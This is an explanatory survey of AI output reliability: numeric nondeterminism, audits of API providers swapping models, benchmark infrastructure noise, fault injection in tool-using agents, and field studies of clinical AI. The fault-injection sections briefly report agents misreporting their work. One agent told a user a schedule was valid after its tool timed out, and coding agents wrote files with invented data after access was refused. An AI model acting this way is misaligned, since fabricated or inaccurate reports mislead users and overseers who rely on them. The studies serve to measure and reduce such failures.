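The batch size affects how the GPU divides its arithmetic, most of which consists of long sums. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. The GPU therefore adds the same numbers in a different order.

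The order of the additions matters because computers round after each one. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result of 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, the final result of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Models usually work in 16-bit formats that keep two or three significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products, which could be as large as a million.

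Such a difference usually changes nothing, because one token is clearly more probable than the others. But sometimes two tokens have similar probabilities, and the difference can change which one the model chooses. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. When they ran the same question in a different computing set-up, "have" came first, by 46.65% to 46.64%. Because the model uses its earlier words to choose the next one, the two answers can diverge from that point.

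Thinking Machines Lab disputes, with good evidence, Yuan and colleagues' claim that the order changes because parallel threads finish at unpredictable times. Its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The standard operations that produce an answer do not depend on which thread finishes first, so the same set of requests gives the same set of answers. One user can still get different answers because other users' requests vary. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch size as the largest source of differences in SGLang, a widely used program for running models, along with a cache that reuses earlier computations.

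The effect on accuracy can be large. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, the standard deviation of the score across set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in the BF16 format, or nearly three problems. It was 5.74 points in FP16, which keeps slightly more digits, and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. The two models that answer without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points even in BF16, because a shorter chain of reasoning has fewer places where a token can change.

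These figures overstate the effect of load alone, since load does not change the type of GPU. The test was also so small that each problem counted for more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model varied by only about 1 point. A busy server makes individual answers hard to reproduce, so a developer who gets a correct answer at night cannot count on getting it again at noon. But the changes in rounding order do not make the model less accurate on average, since there is no obvious reason why one order should produce worse answers than another.

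Engineers can remove the batch effect with operations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which Thinking Machines Lab calls batch-invariant. These operations can be slower because they leave part of the GPU idle when batches are small. Computing everything in FP32 also helps but needs more time and memory. Some newer methods therefore apply a correction only when the two most likely tokens have close scores. *MarginGate* (2026) takes this approach to the batch problem. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) recomputed only the last step of the model in FP32 for such tokens, to bring BF16 and FP16 answers closer together. On one GPU this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more, where the errors came mainly from earlier steps. A busy commercial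 server would often run batches that large.

### Whether a provider runs the model it names

Many companies sell access to the same open models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. A provider can save money by quantising the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. The customer sees only the text of the answers, which vary even when the provider runs the advertised model unaltered. One unexpected answer is therefore not proof of either practice, so auditors have to compare many answers.

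Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a provider and from their own copy of the model. They compared answers in pairs by counting the positions at which both had the same character. From these counts they estimated a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two answers from the reference copy, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ between two from the provider, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ between one of each. If the provider runs the same model as the reference copy, the three averages should be about equal and $D$ close to zero. If the averages are 12, 14 and 10 matching positions, $D$ is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6 (leaving out a scaling factor). To judge whether chance could explain a value this large, the auditor repeatedly draws two samples of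 answers from the reference copy and checks how often $D$ between them is at least as large.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider. The endpoints came from nine companies and covered four of Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. It also says that nobody shared the work with any provider before publication.

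A failed test does not necessarily mean worse answers. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. A pass does not guarantee that an endpoint is running the original model, because the test often missed the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit versions. A failure does not prove dishonesty either, because a provider's settings also change the text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *API-TAIL* that honest providers choose their own default instructions, repetition penalties and other settings, usually without documenting them.

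Their method tries to separate such settings from a substituted model. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model and uses it to score every answer:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For the token at position $t$, the surprisal $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model gives it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal expected if the claimed model had picked the token itself. A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores average about zero. The claimed model would rarely write an answer that still scores above 3. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the auditor raises an alarm if more than 7 of 200 score above 3.

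Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 endpoints they assumed were honest and simulated cheating by mixing in answers from other models. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Substitutes from the same model family were harder to detect. With short answers from the previous release of Qwen, served by one provider, the detection rate was 33% with 200 requests and 62% with 400. With long answers from the same release on its developer's own platform, the rate never exceeded 7%.

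Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, caught none of the 10% substitutions in the short-answer tests. The company that built the rival method made this comparison, and Gao and colleagues had tried their test on endpoints where every answer came from the altered model. A more basic uncertainty is that nobody outside a provider knows which endpoints are honest. If one of the 26 endpoints was replacing a few answers, a low alarm rate there would be counted as a success even though the method had missed the substitution.

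The size of the sample decides much of this. If a provider replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of its answers and an auditor can recognise each replaced answer with probability $q$, the chance that $m$ requests reveal nothing is $(1-\varepsilon q)^m$. To bring that chance down to $\delta$, the auditor needs about

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

requests. With 10% of answers replaced, a 20% chance of recognising each and a 5% risk of missing the fraud, that makes 150. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses this formula to plan audits for a provider that swaps a 16-bit model for a 4-bit version. It reports that $q$ depends heavily on the model and on the type of question, so an auditor has to measure it first.

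Customers who buy from unofficial resellers face a greater risk of outright deception. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three such resellers. At one, answers from both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from those of OpenAI's official service on two sets of questions.

### Changes that nobody announced

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. The best-known study of this, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first edition of the paper, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

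Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 still nearly always called them prime, while the June version nearly always called them composite. Neither version could do the task, and only the usual answer had changed. The original study also found that the share of generated programs that could be run directly fell from 52% to 10%. Much of that drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code and the test did not remove.

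Narayanan and Kapoor were right that changed behaviour is not lost capability, but the difference may not help a product built on the model much. If the product runs the returned code unedited, the new formatting marks stop it from working, even if the code inside them is good. Such changes can also be accidental, like those caused by faults in Anthropic's own servers, which the company described in 2025.

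Monitoring has become much cheaper since then. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and record the probabilities the service reports for the possible choices. These vary slightly between requests, for reasons such as batching, so the method compares averages over many requests. It can detect a single step of additional training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, but it works only if the service reveals probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them, using only the first token of each answer, and tests it on live services. Either method can show that something changed, such as the weights or the way the provider runs them, but not whether a customer would notice.

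### Computing resources and agent scores

AI agents work by running commands and reading the results, so they also depend on the computer that runs those commands. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic engineers gave the same Claude model the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it used more than the benchmark's recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which is more than the gap between many leading models.

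Under the strict limit, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors, often because a brief peak in memory use shut the task down. Tripling the limit reduced this to 2.1% but barely changed the score, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. With still more resources, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 because the agent could now use methods that needed them. In one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of standard tools. If memory is short, the installation fails before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

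The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic tested mainly its own models and says it has not checked others rigorously. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly under heavy traffic, but they did not measure this. They advise scepticism about score differences of less than 3 points between agents unless both are known to have run on the same computing set-up.

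Chance alone can produce gaps of that size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Tasks can also go out of date when outside software they rely on changes. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged.

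Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processor limits for version 4.0, and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but the scores do not show how an agent will perform on a company's own machines. A team that picks an agent for its score on a server with generous limits may get a different result when it runs that agent in a small container, even with the same model.

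### What users can pin or verify

Providers often let customers pin a dated version of a model, which protects them from planned updates, but the batch size, type of GPU and number format can still change. Temperature 0 and a fixed random seed remove only the deliberate randomness in sampling. To get exactly the same answer every time, a team has to run an open model itself with batch-invariant software and keep the same hardware and software versions, because Thinking Machines Lab notes that changing either can still change the results.

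A service that runs an open model is also easier to verify, because an auditor can compare it with a private copy. Without a copy of a closed model, a customer can still compare a reseller with the official service, or the official service with its own earlier answers, but neither comparison shows what the developer was running at the start. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) offers a cheap way to tell models apart from text alone. When asked for a random number, each language model returns some numbers more often than others, so the pattern across many one-token answers can identify the model.

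Stronger proof would need the provider's help. According to *One Token Is Enough*, Will Cai and colleagues showed in 2025 that simple comparisons of outputs fail because answers vary even when the provider is honest. They argued for hardware attestation, in which the chip certifies which program and model it ran. Customers cannot add this themselves, but a large customer could ask for it in the contract.

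## Fault injection in AI agents that use tools

An AI agent looks up records, edits files or books flights by calling other programs, known as tools. Each tool is an upstream system that can fail while the agent is partway through a task. Researchers study these failures by breaking tool calls on purpose, a method called fault injection.

### How a test breaks a tool call

The model inside an agent only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request with the tool's name and values for its parameters, such as a city and a date. A program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and either requests another tool call or replies to the user. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for these requests and results.

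The model's only information about what happened inside a tool is the returned text, so a tester can imitate most faults by changing that text. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* with a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The program reads each request, determines whether to inject a fault and, if so, alters, delays or withholds the result. It also logs what it did. Neither the agent nor the tools need any changes.

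*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tests agents with four tool faults. Three are loud, meaning that the agent receives an error message. The message reports a timeout, an unavailable tool or an unknown argument. The last of these errors occurs when a parameter has been renamed, as might happen after the tool's owner updates it. The fourth fault, a wrong value, is silent. The call succeeds, but the test program shifts a number by 20% to 60%, drops an item from a list or replaces a field.

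### One outdated figure, from call to answer

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool for tracing the effects of a single fault. The tool runs an agent on a task with working tools and stores every result. It then reruns the task using the stored results, with one of them altered. If the agent behaves differently, the altered result is the likely cause.

In one AgentCheck scenario, a user asks for the most recent figure for India's population. In the first run, the agent's tool returns about 1.43 billion, for 2024. In the second run, AgentCheck replaces this result with 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census. The new result has the usual format and no error message, but one field gives the year as 2011.

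Three of the five agents, two using Gemini 2.5 Flash and one using Llama 3.3 70B, ignored that field and told the user that the 2011 figure was current. The agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro said that the census figure was out of date and added a United Nations estimate of 1.43 billion. The agent using GPT-4.1 mini answered with a current UN figure.

An obvious fault, such as a timeout, can also lead to a wrong answer. In another scenario, the Llama agent had to check the schedule for an automatic job, but the tool for doing so timed out. The agent told the user that the schedule was valid, although the tool had never returned a result.

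### What agents notice and what they recover from

Kraishan's study is the most careful comparison of loud and silent faults. It used 24 multi-step tasks from an existing benchmark, in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. It tested six models, in three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it acts, and a related model that does not. Each fault occurred once, usually early in the task. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, excluding those in which the fault never took effect, for example because the agent did not call the affected tool.

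Another language model then judged whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. Its input included the call, the result and what the agent said next, but did not indicate whether there had been a fault. According to this judge, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit errors, 58.8% of trials with plausible wrong values and 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly.

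That last figure matters because some of the apparent successes with wrong values must be complaints about something else. If agents make such complaints equally often with or without a fault, they really caught about 88% of the explicit errors and 44% of the wrong values. The figure for wrong values is uncertain because there were few tasks, and the 95% confidence interval around 58.8% runs from 46% to 71%.

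The three kinds of loud fault had almost identical detection rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although they call for different responses. Timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same point in a task, so timing does not explain the gap in their detection rates. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of the result. To catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, for example by noticing that a car's fuel level exceeds its tank's capacity.

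An agent can notice a fault without recovering from it. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run of the same model. This measure is noisy because two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
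| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. The reason is not entirely clear, because Kraishan writes both that later calls behave normally after a fault and that no retry can undo the loss of a tool. Renaming a parameter added the most work, nearly two extra steps on average. Some agents also kept returning to one tool, with at least three consecutive calls in up to 22% of trials with a fault, though they usually changed the request each time.

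Wrong values look almost harmless in the last column because of how Kraishan measured recovery. The test program altered only what the agent read and left the environment intact. An agent that gives a customer the wrong account balance can still leave the account in the right state, which would count as a recovery under Kraishan's measure.

This also makes it hard to tell whether noticing a fault helps. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Among trials with the same fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also controlled for the model.

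### Temporary and permanent faults

Agents cope well with errors that are both obvious and brief. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 simulated tasks such as booking a meeting or a flight. One experiment injected a single type of fault at a time, with 80 attempts for each. The success rate was 98.75% with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete results and 93.75% with rate limits (refusals because the agent has made too many requests). Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the agents succeeded in 75 attempts with rate limits and 79 with timeouts, so the ranking depends on a difference of four attempts.

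Gupta also advises developers to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. The experiments do not establish this, because every tool was simulated and Gupta chose the fault rates.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated the two properties of a fault that seem to matter most: whether the tool returns an explicit error or a wrong result, and whether the fault is temporary or permanent. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that chain together several of 270 simulated tools. Each task comes in a version without faults and four versions with faults, one for each combination of these properties. A temporary fault disappears if the agent calls the tool again. If the fault is permanent, the agent must use another tool or, if there is none, admit that it cannot finish the task.

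Some of the nine models they tested are much newer than those Gupta tested. The table shows the share of tasks that each of four of the nine models completed. For the last column, the agent's instructions included a warning that tools may fail.

| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Temporary wrong result | Temporary wrong result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
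| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 3.3% | 9.5% |

Calling the same tool again would have returned the right result in every case in the last two columns. Without a warning, the agents rarely completed the task, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the agents trusting tool output too much.

Wrong values hardly affected recovery in Kraishan's tests but ruined nearly every task in ToolMaze. This is probably because ToolMaze feeds one tool's result into the next, so a wrong result spoils whatever follows unless the agent notices it. In Kraishan's tests, an agent could often reach the right end state without noticing anything. A company assessing how much silent faults would hurt its own agent should therefore look at what the agent does with each value. An agent that only reports a wrong figure will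 mislead a reader, while one that passes the figure to a payment tool may also send the wrong amount.

### A mix of faults from public bug reports

The studies so far chose their faults by judgement, but Iannillo and colleagues tried to base theirs on problems that people had reported. They collected discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, and kept 57,240 threads after filtering. GPT-4o sorted these by type of failure and by how long it lasted, and human researchers checked a sample of 117.

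Most of the threads, about 42,400, described no failure. The rest yielded 13,824 usable reports, and the researchers set the probability of each injected fault to its share of these reports. For example, 9,075 reports described a permanent explicit error, so that fault had a probability of about 66%. Explicit errors of all durations made up 71% of the mix, wrong or malformed results 19%, and delays or missing responses 10%. Across all these types, permanent faults made up 91%.

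These percentages do not show how often tools fail. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of calls that worked, which bug reports don't record. People are also more likely to report faults that last. If an update breaks every call to a weather tool, several users may complain the same day, but they may never report a timeout that happens once in every thousand calls and clears on the next attempt. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress profile, meaning it is for testing agents under strain.

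The experiment tested two models in three software frameworks for building agents. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions, giving 450 runs per condition and 1,350 in total. The test program was absent in the first condition, present but injecting no faults in the second, and injecting faults in the third. The second condition served as the baseline, and its scores were close to those of the first.

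With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The share of runs that finished fell only from 97% to 91% for the larger model and from 99% to 96% for the smaller one. Even among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%, so a developer who tracked only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the decline in scores.

But the fall in score exaggerates the agents' own weakness. Once the test program selected a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call to every tool. Under the most common fault, the agent had no working tools for the whole run and could not have retrieved live data, however skilled it was. Scores therefore fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about video games, but by only 19% on a unit conversion task, which a model can do from memory.

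The experiment also provides almost no evidence about faults that come and go, because temporary and intermittent faults accounted for only 9 of the 1,905 faults that took effect. At the opposite extreme, each of Kraishan's faults occurred only once. Neither study can show how an agent behaves when a database fails on every third call for ten minutes, which might be harder to diagnose than a persistent fault or a single one.

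### Larger models and reasoning models

A more capable model may not handle faults better. Iannillo and colleagues compared two versions of gpt-oss, an open model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Under faults, the larger one kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also finished slightly fewer runs, though that difference could be due to chance.

The paper's title, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is stronger than the evidence. The researchers compared the share of its normal score that each model kept under faults. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to +0.37, so either model could have a large advantage. The tasks were also easy enough that the two models scored about the same without faults, and a better model has little chance to show its advantage if every tool is broken. The choice of framework may have mattered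 more than model size, but the researchers call that evidence only suggestive.

Across six open models, Zhu and colleagues found that for each tenfold increase in parameters, success without faults rose by about 18 percentage points and recovery from faults by about 5. They infer that as models get larger, they improve much faster at ordinary tasks than at handling faults.

This trend is also weak evidence, because the six models come from four developers and differ in training as well as size. The best comparison is between two Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Without injected faults, they completed 41.5% and 42.0% of tasks, although the trend predicts a gap of about 19 points. Differences between model families must therefore explain much of the trend.

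The evidence on reasoning is somewhat better because Kraishan compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same family on the same tasks and faults. The reasoning models treated the tool's result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about as often as the non-reasoning models. Much of the difference in noticing problems comes from the Qwen pair, where it was 16.6 points. The difference for the Claude pair was smaller and depended on the statistical method, and the difference for the DeepSeek pair could be due to chance. The DeepSeek reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool requests as ordinary text, so the tools never ran.

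Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps an agent find another course of action more than it helps with checking results. But the judge relied on what the agent reported, so, as Kraishan acknowledges, an agent that detected a problem without reporting it would count as having missed it. A reasoning model might detect a problem in its preliminary reasoning and change its plan without mentioning the problem, which would also produce fewer reported problems and more changes of plan.

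Gupta's results weakly support the view that extra deliberation doesn't help. Of the two agent designs in that study, the one that wrote reflections on its failures before trying again recovered from 35 of 52 faults, while the simpler one recovered from 38 of 47, though that gap could easily be chance. Still, neither study gives developers a reason to pay for a reasoning model to handle broken tools better.

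### Prompts and the delivery of errors

Telling the agent to be careful, the simplest remedy, made no measurable difference in Kraishan's test. Kraishan added a line to the instructions of the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected 60.6% of wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it.

The warning in ToolMaze worked much better for some models. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate when tools temporarily returned wrong results from 6.8% to 43.3%, though MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve. One difference is that the ToolMaze warning was more specific. It told agents to check that fields were present, values were reasonable and types matched, and to stop and explain if they could not complete a step.

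The faults also differed. Many of the wrong results in ToolMaze were obviously absurd, such as answers that contradicted themselves, broke the laws of physics or had nothing to do with the question. An agent can find such problems if it looks for them. But a share price that is 30% too high may look normal, and telling the agent to check it will not help unless the agent has another source. The scoring may also explain part of the improvement on permanent faults. ToolMaze gives credit for stopping when no solution exists, but the standard instructions told agents to complete everything and did not mention that they could stop.

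An agent can notice an explicit error and still respond to it badly. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that where the error message appears in the conversation affects what the model does next. Each message in a conversation is labelled as coming from the user, the model or a tool, and errors normally arrive in tool messages. When they did, five of six open models retried the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases, even though retrying was the right response. When the researchers removed the failed call and described the error in a user message instead, the same five models nearly always responded correctly.

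Deleting the failed call also made some models far less likely to stop when an error was impossible to fix, such as a refusal of access. Llama 3.3 70B normally stopped in 95% of these cases, but in only 2% when a note replaced the failed call. It stopped every time when the researchers left the failed call in the conversation and put the same note in a new user message after it. The note included a sentence about what to do, for example that a retry should work, so these results show how well models follow advice about an error, not how well they diagnose one.

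Woo and colleagues then built this last method into the software that runs the model and tested it on the other researchers' tasks. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, it raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The gains might have been larger if the method had recognised more errors, since its rules led to the correct advice for only 30% of them. On Kraishan's tasks it made no measurable difference. Woo and colleagues point out that the method affects a single decision, while Kraishan's measure depends on the final state of a long task. The method also does nothing about wrong values, because it acts only when it recognises an error.

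In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service and write the results to a file, but the service refused access. Without the new method, the agent wrote the file anyway in 5 of 12 runs, which meant inventing the data. With the method, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The test used only two models with six tasks each, so the exact rates are unreliable.

Some faults have to be fixed outside the model. Mazumder and Lia found that an automatic retry raised the Llama agent's passes on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, but its passes on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 of 10. A retry doesn't correct stale data because a database that holds an old figure returns it again.

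### What the scores have in common

Three of the studies allow a rough comparison of loud and silent faults, although each measured something different.

| Study | What counted as success | Loud faults | Silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | The agent treats the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Mazumder and Lia | The agent passes the checks for that fault | 92.0% | 47.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | The agent recovers from a temporary fault after a warning | 81.4% | 27.7% |

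The silent faults were harder than the loud ones in all three, across different tasks and about 20 models, which makes this the best-supported finding in this research. How much harder they are depends on how well they are hidden. Mazumder and Lia wrote their silent scenarios themselves but adapted most of their loud ones from an existing benchmark, and they say their findings should be read as a hypothesis.

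The studies also differ in what they count as a good response. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent told the user it could not reach the map search tool and offered to try another approach. It scored 0 on every measure because it had not produced an answer based on the tool. Another agent converted units from memory without calling any tool and received 9.3 out of 10 for completing the task. Mazumder and Lia's checks for a failed tool reward an honest report, and ToolMaze rewards one when the task has no solution. An agent trained to do well by one of these standards could do badly by another, and for most users an honest admission is better than a guess.

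Other benchmarks inject faults into different parts of the system. AgentChaos alters the responses from the language model's service and leaves the tools alone, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). Woo and colleagues report that its faults reduced success by up to 50 points. Because these faults affect the model's service, the figure cannot be compared with results for broken tools. The similarly named AgentChaosBench, from *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), has 275 runs and tests whether someone can identify the injected fault from the system's records afterwards.

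The way researchers score the runs adds another uncertainty. Gupta's scores come from fixed rules about the final state, which are repeatable but ignore what the agent tells the user. Iannillo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade each run five times and took the median. This reduces random variation but does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for complete-looking answers. In Kraishan's check of 92 trials, the judge agreed with a human coder on 86%. Errors at that rate could shift the detection figures by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 32 points.

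## Field studies of health models whose surroundings changed

Researchers who inject faults choose each one and know when it occurs. In a working clinic, a dim room, a slow connection and a hurried nurse may all affect the same patient's result, so researchers have to work out afterwards what went wrong, and often they can't be sure. But by studying real use, they find problems that nobody thought to include in a test, and they record how staff and patients responded.

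### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google Health had built a model that recognised the disease in photographs with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result within ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in 11 Thai clinics.

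Before the clinics began using the model, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist. Beede and colleagues report that the reply typically took one or two weeks, but it could take up to ten weeks according to MIT Technology Review. Most nurses felt they could tell whether an eye was diseased, but not how severe the disease was. The researchers visited the clinics regularly over eight months to observe and interview the nurses.

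The designers had built the model to reject any photograph below a set quality, because a blur or a dark area might hide the relevant part of the eye. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff then told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or had to work. The nurses were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye.

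That figure is a share of images, and the share of patients affected could be higher. If a fifth of images fail and each patient needs one good photograph of each eye, between 20% and 40% of patients have at least one failed image, depending on how often both of a patient's images fail. A retaken photograph may succeed.

In the terms used here, a rejected photograph is a loud failure, and a careful engineer would add a check on image quality to prevent silent ones. In the Thai clinics, such a check sent some people on unnecessary trips. A lower threshold would have reduced the number of these trips, but the model would have had to judge images that it might misread. A laboratory test can measure how often each threshold leads to a wrong diagnosis, but not how many patients would fail to turn up at the second clinic.

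The connection caused further delays, since the model ran on a remote server. Uploading one image took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and the internet sometimes failed. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. That is 12 minutes per patient. Two uploads would take at most three minutes, so outages, repeated photographs or the ordinary work of a visit must account for the rest.

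Nurses retook rejected photographs or tried to edit them to get the system to accept them, which sometimes wasted more time. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers eventually changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The specialists made the decision in these cases, so neither the model nor the lighting had to change.

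The observations took place alongside a study of the model's accuracy, whose results looked much better. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients and an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. The two results are compatible because the accuracy figure doesn't account for how long patients waited for the model's decisions. The study referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for reasons that included disease, unusable images and poor eyesight, so the total doesn't show how many people made the trip because of a bad photograph.

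Google staff helped evaluate Google's product, though they published unflattering findings. They also saw benefits. For example, nurses could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Two years later, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in The Lancet Digital Health, observed that slow internet and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

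### A hospital that replaced its records software

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston moved its intensive care records from a system called CareVue to one called MetaVision. The old system stored heart rate under the code 211, and the new one used 220045. The measurement and the kind of patient were the same, but any program that searched for code 211 found no heart rates in the new records.

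Suppose a model estimates the risk of death from heart rate alone. It converts the reading into a score $z$, the number of standard deviations above the average in its training data, and then computes log-odds of −3 + 0.5$z$. That average is 85 beats a minute, with a standard deviation of 15. A patient with a heart rate of 130 has $z = 3$, which gives log-odds of −1.5 and a risk of about 18%.

After the switch, the column for code 211 is empty, and the software fills the gap with the average, so $z = 0$ and the risk is about 5%. The column for code 220045 contains the heart rate of 130, but it was empty throughout training, so the model learned no weight for it. A patient with a normal heart rate of 85 also gets about 5%, so the model can't distinguish the two patients, although both risks look reasonable.

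The remedy is to define one input called "heart rate" that takes its value from either code. The patient with a rate of 130 then gets 18% under both systems, and the model needs no change.

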